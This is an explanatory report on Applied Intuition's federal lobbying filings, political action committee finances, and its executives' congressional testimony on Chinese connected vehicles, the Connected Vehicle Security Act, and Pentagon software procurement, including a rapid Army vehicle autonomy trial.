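# Applied Intuition's lobbying and policy advocacy on autonomous vehicles and defense AI

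## Who lobbies for Applied Intuition, and what do the disclosures show?

Applied Intuition is a software company in Sunnyvale, California, founded in 2017 by Qasar Younis, the chief executive, and Peter Ludwig, the chief technology officer. It sells tools for building and testing autonomy, which is software that lets a vehicle, aircraft or vessel sense, decide and act without continuous human control. Its customers are carmakers, industrial machine makers and armed forces. Much of the business is simulation, in which engineers test a vehicle's software in virtual situations to find failures before trying it on a road. The company also sells its own operating systems and autonomy software, and markets all its products as "physical AI", its term for AI that operates machines in the physical world. According to Applied Intuition's *Government Affairs Associate*, a job notice, 18 of the top 20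 carmakers use its products, as do customers in trucking, construction, mining and agriculture. Applied Intuition's *2025 In Review* adds that the company gained software for AI-piloted fighter jets and drone swarms by buying another firm, EpiSci. In June 2025, the company announced a $600 million fundraise and tender offer at a valuation of $15 billion (Applied Intuition, 2025).

The federal government buys from Applied Intuition and writes rules for its customers. In January 2025, Applied Intuition (2025) announced a production contract from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office for data and AI. Applied Intuition (2026) announced a further CDAO selection in May 2026, and Applied Intuition's *News & Insights* lists a $25 million Navy award from October. Congress funds such programs in two yearly steps: authorization, which sets defense policy, and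 appropriations, which provide the money. In testimony to a congressional committee in 2024, Ludwig credited the committee's reforms and funding support for the company's work with the Pentagon. The company's stake in civilian policy is less direct. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) described a House bill that would allow more driverless cars on public roads and override state laws requiring a driver in commercial vehicles. As a supplier of testing tools, Applied Intuition would probably gain from such a law through its customers.

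### How a lobbying disclosure works

Most of the public record of this lobbying comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. A registrant gives Congress the names of its lobbyists and the issues they will raise, then files a report every quarter. An outside firm registers separately for each client and reports its income from that client. A company with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses, including what it pays outside firms, so adding the two figures can count the same money twice. For example, if a company spends $200,000 in a quarter, including $60,000 paid to a lobbying firm, the company reports $200,000 and the firm reports the same $60,000 again.

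The reported amounts are also imprecise. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that republishes the filings, registrants round to the nearest $10,000. They need not disclose quarterly amounts below $3,000, or below $13,000 if they have in-house lobbyists. Some also include spending that does not belong in the report, such as money spent lobbying state governments.

A quarterly report lists the bills or subjects lobbied on, the lobbyists, and the bodies they contacted, but only at the level of "House of Representatives". Lobbyists don't have to name the member they met or state what they asked for. An entry on an appropriations bill could mean they asked for more money, asked for a change of wording, or opposed the whole bill.

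The Act does not count speeches, articles or testimony before a congressional committee as lobbying contacts, so the company did not have to disclose Ludwig's testimony in 2024 and 2025. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying also need not register. That may be why neither founder is listed as a lobbyist in the company's 2022 registration or its 2023 report, although both have met members of Congress.

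### The filings since 2022

The company's first outside lobbyists came from Cornerstone Government Affairs, a Washington firm. Cornerstone Government Affairs' *Lobbying Registration* (2022) took effect on 19 January of that year, to seek funds for "independent enhanced virtual testing and evaluation" of domestic and military autonomous vehicles. Applied Intuition sells virtual testing. Oprysko and Lippman (2022), in *Applied Intuition builds out D.C. operations*, reported that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO, had selected the company early that year for a blanket purchase agreement covering the testing and evaluation of AI and autonomy. Such an agreement sets the terms for an agency's orders but does not fund them. An appropriation for virtual testing could have helped pay for such orders, though the registration does not link the request to this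 agreement.

Applied Intuition's *Lobbying Registration* (2022) followed, effective 4 April, and listed one in-house lobbyist, Nicholas Kazvini-Gore. The stated aim had widened from money to "federal investments and policy reform" in support of "safe and trusted autonomy" through modeling and simulation. The company did not specify which policies it wanted to reform. It was also expanding its presence around Washington. Oprysko and Lippman described a new office in Rosslyn, across the river from the capital, and the hiring of Elizabeth Down, a policy analyst from Tiber Creek Group. They also mentioned an upcoming symposium with the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Expected guests included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and investor in the company, and Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber matters.

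ProPublica's *Lobbying by Applied Intuition, Inc* lists nine quarterly reports that Cornerstone filed after registering. If the firm filed every quarter, the last report covers the first quarter of 2024. Cornerstone's lobbyists contacted Congress and the Departments of Defense and Transportation.

For the third quarter of 2023, Applied Intuition (2023) reported in-house expenses of $140,000. Kazvini-Gore and a second lobbyist, Sebastian De Luca, contacted both houses about the 2024 transportation and defense appropriations bills, specifically the use of modeling and simulation to deploy autonomy. The $140,000 should cover only federal lobbying, because the company calculated it under the LDA's definitions. Registrants may instead use tax-law definitions, which can include state lobbying. The total should also already include Cornerstone's fee for the quarter, if the firm was still working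 for the company.

Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm hired by Applied Intuition in July 2024, reported $60,000 of income for the first quarter of 2025. Its lobbyists contacted the House and Senate about autonomous systems at the CDAO, the Air Force and the Navy in the defense appropriations bills for fiscal year 2026. The report does not mention transportation. Cornerstone had described Applied Intuition's business as "autonomous product engineering and development", while Holland & Knight described it as software for unmanned systems related to national security. The CDAO awarded Applied Intuition its production contract in the same quarter, so Holland & Knight was lobbying on the budget of an office that was already its client's customer.

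The vehicle work may have gone to another firm, ATS Communications, which trades as Silbey Strategies. Its client record for Applied Intuition in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database is effective from 1 March 2025 and has the description "Vehicle autonomy". The entries for the two firms are consistent with a division of labor but too brief to establish one. Applied Intuition also continued to lobby in-house. Congress.wiki, a site that aggregates filings, lists the company's own reports up to the first quarter of what appears to be 2026 and names Jason Suslavich as a lobbyist.

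In the table, a dash marks a gap in the figures or subjects. It does not mean that lobbying stopped.

| Period | Registrant | Amount | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 to Q1 2024 | Cornerstone Government Affairs | — | Funding for virtual testing of autonomous vehicles |
| Q2 2022 to Q2 2023 | Applied Intuition, in-house | — | Federal investment and policy reform for autonomy |
| Q3 2023 | Applied Intuition, in-house | $140,000 (expenses) | 2024 transportation and defense appropriations |
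| Q4 2023 to Q1 2026 | Applied Intuition, in-house | — | Mainly defense and budget bills |
| Q2 2026 onward | Applied Intuition, in-house | — | — |
| Q3 and Q4 2024 | Holland & Knight | — | — |
| Q1 2025 | Holland & Knight | $60,000 (income) | 2026 defense appropriations: CDAO, Air Force, Navy |
| Q2 2025 onward | Holland & Knight | — | — |
| March 2025 onward | Silbey Strategies | — | Vehicle autonomy (client description) |

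The 2023 figure is the company's total spending, while the 2025 figure is only what a single firm earned from it, so the two do not show that spending fell.

### Lobbyists from Congress

When a lobbyist first appears in a filing for a client, the registrant must disclose any covered post the lobbyist held in Congress or the executive branch during the previous twenty years. ProPublica lists twelve Cornerstone lobbyists for Applied Intuition, nine of whom had held such a post. The list includes everyone who ever appeared on a filing for the company, so fewer may have been working for it at any given time. The original registration listed only three lobbyists.

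Several of the lobbyists had worked for the committees that control the relevant funding. William Smith had been staff director of the House Appropriations Committee, and William Todd had served on the professional staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Anthony Lazarski had been on the professional staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and had advised Senator Jim Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican when Applied Intuition hired the firm. Christopher Sarley had worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles vehicle safety law, and Charles Carithers had worked for the homeland security committees of both chambers.

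Others had worked for individual members of Congress. Christopher Hodgson had worked for Steve Scalise, then the House majority whip, and John Bohanan for Steny Hoyer, a Democratic whip. Joseph Barton had been a legislative assistant to John Boehner. James Richards had been chief of staff to Representative Pearce and had earlier handled appropriations for two other members.

Government experience was more modest on the in-house side, where Kazvini-Gore had advised Representative Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, on national security and interned with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Among Holland & Knight's five lobbyists in early 2025, Natalie Gilbert was new to the account and declared an internship with Senator Jacky Rosen. The filings list no government post for the other four, or for De Luca in the 2023 report, but none of them was new in those filings, so an earlier report could contain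 a declaration.

### The political action committee

Applied Intuition also has a political action committee (PAC), a registered fund that can collect personal donations from a company's staff and give them to candidates. The PAC filed its statement of organization on 18 November 2022, just after the midterm elections. According to ProPublica's *Applied Intuition, Inc. Political Action Committee (Applied Pac)*, it took in $5,300 by the end of the year and spent nothing. Its treasurer was Down, the policy analyst the company had hired that spring.

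ProPublica reports that the PAC received $57,526 and spent $48,328 in the 2024 election cycle. Those totals are too low for the two-year cycle. They equal the sum of the PAC's reports for calendar year 2024 alone, excluding superseded versions. Adding the two reports for 2023 brings the totals to about $105,400 received and $100,300 spent, which agrees with the PAC's cash balance at the end of the cycle.

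In the first half of 2025, the PAC received $70,413 and spent $68,888, according to ProPublica. Its spending was almost three-quarters higher than the $39,679 it spent in the first half of 2023, the same point in the previous cycle. These are still small sums for national politics. An established PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, so $68,888 would cover thirteen maximum contributions. The PAC made no independent expenditures in any of the three cycles, so it paid for no campaigning of its own for or against a candidate. The summary totals do not identify the candidates it supported, who should be named in its itemized reports to the Federal Election Commission.

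### A congressman's visit and the job notices

A filing that lists the "House of Representatives" as a body contacted gives little idea of how a company tries to win over a legislator. *Applied Hosts Congressional Delegation at Silicon Valley HQ* (2022), Applied Intuition's own account, describes one example, a visit by Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, to its headquarters, then in Mountain View. Wittman was vice ranking member of the House Armed Services Committee and the senior Republican on its seapower subcommittee.

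Younis and Ludwig gave presentations, as did Don Burnette, the chief executive of Kodiak Robotics, a self-driving truck company that tests its software on Applied Intuition's simulator. Wittman then rode in one of Kodiak's trucks. Kodiak suited the message that autonomy is dual-use (both civilian and military), because it had won an Air Force small-business contract to develop autonomous vehicles for the flightline at Dover Air Force Base and had used Applied Intuition's tools to build a virtual copy of the base. Ludwig said in the same post that "increased and targeted DOD funding" would lead to more such partnerships. Wittman praised both companies' expertise and looked forward to further work on modernizing the Department of Defense, but the post records no promise of money or legislation.

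The company's job postings describe the daily work in more detail. Applied Intuition's *Director of Government Affairs* (2024) placed the job in the Defense Team and asked for someone willing to register as a federal lobbyist. The duties included building relationships with members and staff of the authorization and appropriations committees, and drafting legislative language, hearing testimony and position papers. Applied Intuition's *Director of Government Affairs* (2026), dated July, kept most of these duties but placed the job in a "Government Team", with a salary of $150,000 to $250,000. The new director would also work with the business development teams. Lobbying and sales are evidently closely linked at the company, as one might expect when the customer's budget comes from Congress.

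Applied Intuition's notice for a more junior associate post, paying $80,000 to $140,000, lists duties that include managing the PAC, working with outside consultants and trade associations, and drafting legislative language. Such drafting is normal work for a corporate lobbying office, and a job notice cannot show whether any of the company's wording reached a bill.

### Spending beside Palantir and Shield AI

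Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, spends far more on lobbying than Applied Intuition. Legis1, a political news and data service, used Palantir's own filing to put its in-house expenses for April to June 2026 at $2.08 million, compared with $1.64 million in the same months of 2025. Shield AI's products are closer to Applied Intuition's, since its Hivemind software pilots aircraft autonomously. Shield AI reported $350,000 for the same quarter, according to Legis1, but listed no bills or issues, so only its spending can be compared with Applied Intuition's.

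Applied Intuition's $140,000 from the third quarter of 2023 is about one-fifteenth of Palantir's sum and two-fifths of Shield AI's. But the figures compared are almost three years apart, and Applied Intuition has hired two more outside firms since then. It could well have caught up with Shield AI by mid-2026, but it would have had to increase its quarterly spending nearly fifteenfold to match Palantir.

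## What has the company argued about Chinese vehicles and the rules for self-driving cars?

Applied Intuition's lobbying reports list the bills it follows but not what it wants from them. Its clearest statement on Chinese cars came in Peter Ludwig's testimony to the House Select Committee on China on 11 December 2025. The committee's *Trojan Horse* (2025) names two other witnesses, Elaine Dezenski of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and former British diplomat Charles Parton of the Royal United Services Institute. Both also warned of the danger from China's industry, so Ludwig's argument met little resistance at the hearing.

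### Cheap cars that run on software

Ludwig began by saying that carmakers used to compete on engines and transmissions but now compete increasingly on software that perceives the car's surroundings, plans its movements and improves through updates after the sale. Applied Intuition concluded in its account of the testimony, *AI, Autonomy, and America's New Strategic Infrastructure* (2025), that such vehicles are becoming "strategic infrastructure" because they move people, goods and sensitive data. Few people would dispute the technical claims, but calling cars infrastructure is a political judgment. It suits a company that sells the software, because governments tend to protect and fund infrastructure.

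McMullan (2025), in *China's Auto Overcapacity Demands a Response, Experts Tell Select Committee*, quoted Ludwig as saying that Chinese makers had recently moved from decent copies to original cars similar in quality to the best Western ones. He said "highly intelligent vehicles" sold for as little as $10,000, a third of the cost of American models. The company's own account instead gives roughly $10,000 as the price of such cars in general. The difference matters because the cheapest Chinese car may not rival the best Western one.

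Ludwig attributed the low prices to long-term industrial policy, subsidies and control of key components, for which the company's examples are rare earths, some semiconductors and lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light. Others at the hearing agreed about the subsidies. According to Gulf News' *China's 'spy cars' alarm US lawmakers over automotive, national security threats*, Dezenski blamed "massive overcapacity" driven by the state, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said Chinese electric cars often sold for less than they cost to make. Parton (2025), in *The Threat from Chinese cellular (IoT) Module Companies*, gave a small example involving cellular modules, the parts that connect a car to the internet. A foreign manufacturer had told Parton that Chinese modules were persistently about 20% cheaper than others. Yet the chipset makes up most of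 a module's cost, and foreign firms were getting chipsets just as cheaply.

But Parton also credited "highly efficient manufacturing", and Ludwig mentioned China's investment in technical talent and a home market where more than 100 manufacturers compete to innovate. The whole argument depends on how much of the price gap comes from subsidy and how much from competition. If competition explains much of it, a ban would shield American makers from good engineering as well as unfair trade.

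### What a connected car could do

Ludwig argued that connected vehicles built in China are a security risk. Because they exchange data with outside networks and can receive software updates remotely, he said, they could record roads, routes and habits, take commands from abroad, and become the "TikTok of physical AI". The company added that under China's policy of civil-military fusion, the data could help the country's armed forces.

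Applied Intuition called these risks "not hypothetical" and pointed to Chinese-built buses in British cities, but it reported only that the buses later raised security concerns, not that any incident had occurred. Parton gave firmer examples. After Russians stole John Deere farm machinery in Ukraine, John Deere switched it off through its cellular modules. In 2022, according to Parton, the British security services stripped down the prime minister's car because data was passing through its module to China. The original press report did not mention that the car was the prime minister's, a detail Parton attributed to an unnamed senior government source.

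A manufacturer can disable a vehicle remotely, and a module has reportedly sent data from a government car to China, but neither case involves China disabling a vehicle. Parton's scenario of trucks halted on the way to a war is a forecast. Parton supported it with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American critical infrastructure. That operation is evidence of intent, but it did not work through cars. *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (2026), published by Dezenski's think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, likewise claims only that modules could "in theory" shut down the devices that contain them.

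The value of the data depends on the sensor. According to Miller (2026), in *Chris Miller Testimony*, the cameras and lidars of self-driving companies build up a detailed, regularly updated picture of American streets, but driver-assistance equipment may not have the range or resolution to interest a foreign intelligence service.

Parton's evidence also complicates the case for banning Chinese brands. Parton stressed that the same threats apply to an American or European car with a Chinese module inside, and China ships about 69% of the world's modules. Parton had doubts even about modules made in Ohio by Eagle Electronics, an American-funded joint venture, because they use technology from Quectel, the largest Chinese producer. A ban on brands alone would not address these risks, so the documented cases support rules on components and software better than a ban on Chinese cars. The TikTok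 comparison also obscures Parton's ranking of the dangers, which puts dependence on Chinese supply first, then disruption, then data theft.

### Dependence on Chinese cars and parts

Ludwig argued that once Chinese systems are widespread, "unwinding that dependence will be slow, costly, and politically difficult". Lawmakers had in mind the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. Representative Dusty Johnson said at the hearing that the United States had begun a billion-dollar effort to remove Huawei's equipment and still hadn't finished, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers. Cars could be harder to remove because they would belong to millions of households rather than a limited number of telephone companies.

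For now, though, America depends on Chinese parts. Krishnamoorthi held up a brake hose from a Chinese company, Sunsong, and a Chinese-made window regulator, and said that such parts were in "pretty much every American car". A brake hose transmits no data, so the surveillance argument doesn't apply to it, but the worry about supply does. Carmakers that want protection from Chinese cars can still want cheap Chinese parts. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reported that Ford and Tesla had suggested that their Chinese partners set up in Mexico to avoid American tariffs.

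### Ludwig's requests and the company's interest

According to Gulf News, Ludwig answered "yes" when lawmakers asked whether the United States should bar Chinese carmakers and key suppliers. He said that such restrictions fit the Commerce Department's existing rule on connected vehicles and that the rule needed strengthening.

The priorities in the company's account are broader and don't mention a ban. It asked for:

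- reciprocal trade policies and industrial incentives
- a national agenda for the car and autonomy sector, with sustained investment in technical training
- less dependence on Chinese-controlled semiconductors, rare earths and sensors
- standards, export controls and procurement guidance aligned with allies, especially for public fleets

The list also included military acquisition reform, for which the company offered an Army vehicle it had quickly made autonomous as an example.

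Asking for reciprocity is slightly different from asking for a ban. The company objected to Chinese firms having "unfettered access" to the American market while China denies the same to American firms. If China opened its market, that objection would disappear, but the security objection would remain because the cars would still send data and receive updates. Ludwig's "yes" makes most sense if security is the main concern, but then reciprocity adds little to the argument.

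Applied Intuition has a commercial interest in the policy on Chinese vehicles that Ludwig testified about, though that does not make Ludwig's argument wrong. The company's customers include carmakers that would have to compete with $10,000 cars, and its own operating system and autonomy software could face Chinese rivals.

It is unclear whether the company also has customers in China. Ludwig said that its team attends the country's auto show every year, as most global companies in the industry do. The company says it serves 18 of the top 20 carmakers. The Chinese carmakers BYD, SAIC and Geely are among the twenty largest by number of cars sold, so if the company used that ranking, at least one of them would have to be a customer. It may have used another ranking or left out Chinese carmakers.

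### The Commerce rule and the Connected Vehicle Security Act

Chinese carmakers were already shut out of the American market when Ludwig testified. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage* traces the legal authority for this to a 2019 executive order in which President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to information and communications technology. The Biden administration used that authority in January 2025 to finalize a Commerce Department rule against connected-vehicle software and hardware linked to China or Russia. According to Parton, the rule stops Chinese manufacturers from selling connected vehicles in the United States, and then bans other makers' cars if they contain Chinese connectivity software or hardware.

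A later administration could repeal the rule. At the December hearing, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, suggested putting it into law, as the Denver Gazette's *Auto lobby* (2025) reported. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act (S. 4429) on 29 April 2026. Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 8730, on 11 May. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that lobbies for Applied Intuition, noted that the bill covers more countries than the rule and defines connectivity hardware more broadly.

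| | Commerce rule (2025) | Connected Vehicle Security Act (December 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Russia | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| Vehicles | No sales of connected vehicles by Chinese makers | No import, manufacture or sale from 1 January 2027 |
| Software | Banned after 2026 | Banned from model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Banned after 2029 | Banned from 1 January 2030, with some further parts later |
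| Duration | Until an administration changes it | At least until 2042 |

IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) gives the Act's starting dates, and Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026) gives the 2042 date. The Commerce Department could grant waivers, and violators would face civil penalties, according to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026).

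Congress has struggled most with how to define a Chinese carmaker. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the ban that covered any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership, wherever it built its cars. That would have included Mercedes-Benz, because BAIC, a Chinese state-owned carmaker, owns nearly 10% of it and the chairman of Geely owns about the same amount. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that the bill needed substantial revision before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). In September, Senator Rand Paul, the lone holdout, objected that the bill could unfairly include Mercedes, and it stalled until after the midterm elections (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*).

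The sponsors announced a revised text in early December. According to Claims Journal, the Chinese ownership threshold would be 20% until 2029 and 15% from 2030, and the Commerce Department could exempt individual carmakers. Mercedes, which is just under 20% Chinese-owned, could keep selling for now but would need a waiver or a smaller Chinese stake by 2030. Mercedes and the United Auto Workers support the new version.

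As of 5 December 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill. The House planned to vote the following week under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, the sponsors hoped for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Slotkin said that 99 senators are believed to be in favor, with Paul the only uncertain one. President Trump would then have to sign the bill. He said in January and again in September that Chinese carmakers were welcome to build cars in the United States.

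Applied Intuition is not on the sponsors' published list of supporters. *Moreno, Slotkin Win Broad Support to Defend American Auto Industry* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 31 July 2026) includes statements from General Motors, Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, several unions and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade body for autonomy companies. The omission is weak evidence, since the list covers only organizations that praised the committee's vote. Ludwig had called for a stronger rule months before the bill existed, and the bill would provide one, but agreeing with its aim is not the same as endorsing its text. The bill's ownership thresholds could also affect the company's customers.

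### The case against a ban

The ban would most obviously hurt car buyers. Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, called it a blow to Americans who have watched other countries get well-priced, high-tech Chinese cars. Ludwig's own figures strengthen this objection, because the better and cheaper the cars are, the more buyers lose by not having them. At the hearing, Ludwig responded to the appeal of low costs by saying that cost-cutting can raise GDP and share prices in the short term, but losing a critical industry costs far more. That argument addresses executives who move production abroad. It is a weaker answer to a household that needs a cheap car, unless one accepts that the household would eventually pay for the lost industry too.

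Stumpf also argued that the ban would insulate American carmakers from some of the world's fiercest competition. Chinese companies will keep improving over those fifteen years, a long time in this industry. Chinese brands reached 14.6% of the European market in September 2026, up from 10.7% in the second quarter. Supporters of the ban treat Europe as a warning, but that growth also suggests that many Europeans prefer these cars at these prices. If Ludwig is right about quality, subsidies can explain only part of that preference.

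A ban would not protect American carmakers' sales abroad either. Dezenski told the committee that the United States could protect itself with tariffs but that its allies were not doing the same. Parton did not think the British car industry was ready to give up Chinese parts. The aligned standards Ludwig requested would partly address this problem if allies could be persuaded to adopt them.

Trump's alternative is to let Chinese companies build factories in the United States, provided they employ Americans. This would address much of the concern about jobs but not the concern about data and updates, because a car built in Ohio could still run Chinese software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main lobbying group, also opposes such factories, which would compete with its members. On the day of the hearing, it wrote to House members to ask Congress to keep the factories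 out.

A narrower option is to restrict Chinese modules and software but allow Chinese-branded cars that use neither. This would address the best-documented risks at a lower cost to buyers, but compliance would be hard to verify. Parton argued that nobody can inspect every update for malware, and that a supplier is trustworthy only if Chinese companies have no hand in its source code or later updates. A Chinese carmaker would struggle to prove that. Accepting Parton's standard probably leads to a position close to Ludwig's "yes", though someone who thinks audits can work has much less reason to hold it.

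### Rules for self-driving cars

Applied Intuition has been far less specific about civilian self-driving rules. In its account of the December testimony, the company calls for a national agenda that supports innovation in autonomy, and for standards on connected and autonomous vehicles that match those of allies. Neither request addresses the main disputes in Washington, such as whether federal law should override state restrictions on driverless trucks. The client description in the Silbey Strategies record, "Vehicle autonomy", shows that the company is interested in the subject but not what position it takes.

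It is unclear where the company, Ludwig or Younis stands on the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill for a national framework on self-driving cars. Their positions are also unclear on the new UN framework for automated driving and on changes to the federal safety standards, many of which are written for vehicles with human drivers.

The company's position is also hard to infer from its business. Looser rules would put more self-driving vehicles on the road and enlarge the market for its software. Stricter rules could also help it if they required manufacturers to produce more evidence of safety, because simulation is one way to do that. The company would plausibly gain most from a single national standard that permits driverless vehicles but requires extensive testing, though this is an inference from what it sells.

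The campaign against Chinese technology could also create problems for self-driving vehicles. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, supports the Connected Vehicle Security Act. In its statement in the sponsors' list, the association called it "unfathomable" that driverless trucks on American roads rely on an adversary's technology to navigate, and added that the safest operator of a heavy truck is a trained human. Applied Intuition sells to trucking companies that want to operate without drivers. The two organizations agree about Chinese components, but the association is using the same security argument against autonomy itself.

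## What has the company asked for on defense procurement and autonomous weapons?

Applied Intuition has been much more specific about how the Pentagon should buy software than about civilian self-driving rules. Most of its proposals come from Ludwig's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on 16 September 2024, at a hearing in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. The other witnesses came from Palantir, Shield AI, the drone maker Skydio, and Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats. All five companies sell to the military and wanted it to buy faster.

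They had a friendly audience. The House Committee on Armed Services' official transcript, *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), opens with the chairman, Mike Rogers, recalling an earlier hearing at which Pentagon officials insisted they already had all the authority they needed. Rogers said the committee disagreed.

### Ludwig's complaint

In *Fielding Technology and Innovation*, the written statement for the hearing, Ludwig argued that the Pentagon buys software as if it were hardware. A procurement program sets requirements, builds to them, tests the result and upgrades it years later. Ludwig thought this "waterfall" approach fails for software because the conditions software has to handle keep changing. Russian forces, for example, put car tires on their aircraft to confuse Ukrainian attack drones. Software that recognizes aircraft from images may miss one covered in tires until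 engineers retrain it, and the retraining is useful only if it happens quickly.

Ludwig also objected to the Pentagon's habit of owning its software, calling it an overreaction to many older programs' dependence on a single vendor. He argued that an agency that owns its software has little incentive to keep improving it. Applied Intuition, by comparison, releases new versions every five weeks. At the hearing, Ludwig added that traditional contractors fail to attract the best engineers because they see software as a cost rather than a source of profit.

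Much of the evidence for this came from the car industry. Ludwig said that 18 of the top 20 "non-Chinese" carmakers were customers of the company, so the 18 need not include any Chinese carmakers.

### What he wanted changed

Ludwig's slogan was "buy before build". Federal law already requires the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, but Ludwig said that programs often build their own software without researching what they could buy, and he asked the committee to press them on it. He said the Pentagon should license software from several vendors, make sure the products work together, and own the data from its sensors rather than the software's code.

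Ludwig also wanted programs to use the Software Acquisition Pathway, which Congress created in the NDAA for 2020. A program on this pathway develops and releases software in repeated cycles instead of following one long series of milestones. According to Pentagon figures he cited, programs used the pathway only half as often as another fast route, the Middle Tier of Acquisition. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program used the software pathway for its software and the Middle Tier for the vehicle. It evaluated the vehicle's autonomy software with Applied Intuition's simulation tools.

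Ludwig preferred firm fixed-price contracts, under which the government pays an agreed sum for a product. A contractor that bills for time and materials earns more by taking longer. But a fixed price requires both sides to agree on what the government is buying, which is harder when the product keeps changing, as Ludwig also wanted. He proposed contracts with key deliverables and a roadmap of future features. This arrangement suits a company with a finished product to license better than one that still has to develop its product.

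Ludwig's remaining requests concerned funding for newcomers. He wanted Congress to expand follow-on funding for small-business research contracts, encourage "other transactions" (agreements outside the usual procurement rules), and keep supporting the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Applied Intuition had used all three. Ludwig praised Congress for fully funding the DIU's "hedge fund" for new technologies, but he did not know how much money that was when Rogers asked.

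Applied Intuition later made similar requests in its account of the December 2025 hearing on Chinese cars. It called for faster acquisition reform at the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, and for "many more dual-use companies" among the department's suppliers.

Two months earlier, Jason Brown, a general manager at Applied Intuition, had gone further in *Building for the 10 Day Challenge* (Brown, 2025). Brown wrote that every program office should have money for both prototypes and production. If soldiers in the field found that a prototype worked, that should "automatically unlock the next stage of investment", without a new round of bidding. Brown compared this to venture capital, where a startup raises its next round by showing value to customers and investors. The essay appeared on the website of a16z, the venture firm of Applied Intuition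 investor Marc Andreessen.

### How the committee responded

Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, shared the witnesses' impatience but saw a contradiction in their requests. Companies ask for a "demand signal", a promise of future orders that justifies investment, but also ask the Pentagon to stay flexible. Smith recalled that the government had given United Launch Alliance, a rocket company, ten-year contracts and then could not change course when it needed to. Ludwig replied that the Pentagon should describe its problems instead of dictating requirements. Smith said that this made sense but that it didn't answer his question.

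Shyam Sankar of Palantir gave a better answer, that companies don't need ten-year contracts if the government makes buying decisions often, perhaps every two months. Investors will then fund products in the hope of a sale, he said. Smith accepted the distinction.

Richard Jenkins of Saildrone doubted that easier entry would be enough. The DIU had funded Saildrone in 2016, and the Navy had used its boats, but eight years later the company still had no program of record, which is an established place in the military's plans and budget. Jenkins called the innovation funds "Band-Aids" and proposed a bridge fund to pay for proven systems during the two years before regular appropriations arrive. Smith partly blamed Congress for giving the Pentagon new authority but little money it could move around, and for grandstanding whenever an experiment failed.

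Near the end of the hearing, Rogers invited the witnesses and their counterparts in industry to send the committee "specific statutory language". Applied Intuition was well placed to do so because its government affairs staff draft such language.

### Ten days to an autonomous Army vehicle

Since 2025, the company's favorite example has been the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier made of welded pipes, with no roof or windshield. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, visited the company in the spring of 2025 and challenged it to make the vehicle drive itself.

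In the December 2025 account, Applied Intuition said the vehicle was driving autonomously off-road within six days and that soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division were testing it in Louisiana two weeks later. The company's *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (June 2025) instead gives ten days. The figures could both be right if the vehicle first drove off-road within six days and the whole system, including a Humvee fitted out as a mobile command post, was delivered within ten.

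Driscoll's version roughly agrees. Schere (2025), in *Driscoll suggests Army can take a page from Silicon Valley business model*, quoted him as saying that the company sent a video after ten days and that soldiers were testing the vehicle within 25 days of the start. Although this account comes from the Army, it is hardly independent, because Driscoll had set the challenge and was campaigning for faster buying.

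The work went quickly partly because the team installed a robot that turned the steering wheel and pressed the pedals, then added software the company had already developed for other vehicles. From the Humvee, operators could set routes, watch the vehicle's progress, receive hazard warnings and take remote control. Over two weeks, the vehicle went on missions ranging from joyrides to carrying supplies and scouting ahead of a squad. Company engineers stayed with the soldiers throughout and updated the software as problems came up.

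The trial showed that a company with mature software can convert one vehicle very quickly and learn from soldiers within weeks. That is an achievement and supports Ludwig's complaint about slow programs, but it is much weaker evidence that the vehicle was ready for use. Neither the company nor Driscoll disclosed the distance driven, how often a person had to intervene, or the cost. The trial was also a training exercise with developers on hand, which an ordinary unit would not have. It is also unclear whether an army would use pedal-pressing robots to convert thousands of vehicles.

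The Army treated reliability as an open question. In August 2025, it announced three agreements to fit autonomy software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, an effort that its project manager said would let the service "assess the reliability of commercial autonomy" (SOFX, *US Army Awards Contract for Development of Autonomous Ground Vehicles*). Minadeo (2025), in *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs*, reported that Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI would share $15.5 million, with tests due in May 2026 and six months with an Army unit. None of the agreements went to Applied Intuition, and it is unclear whether the company competed.

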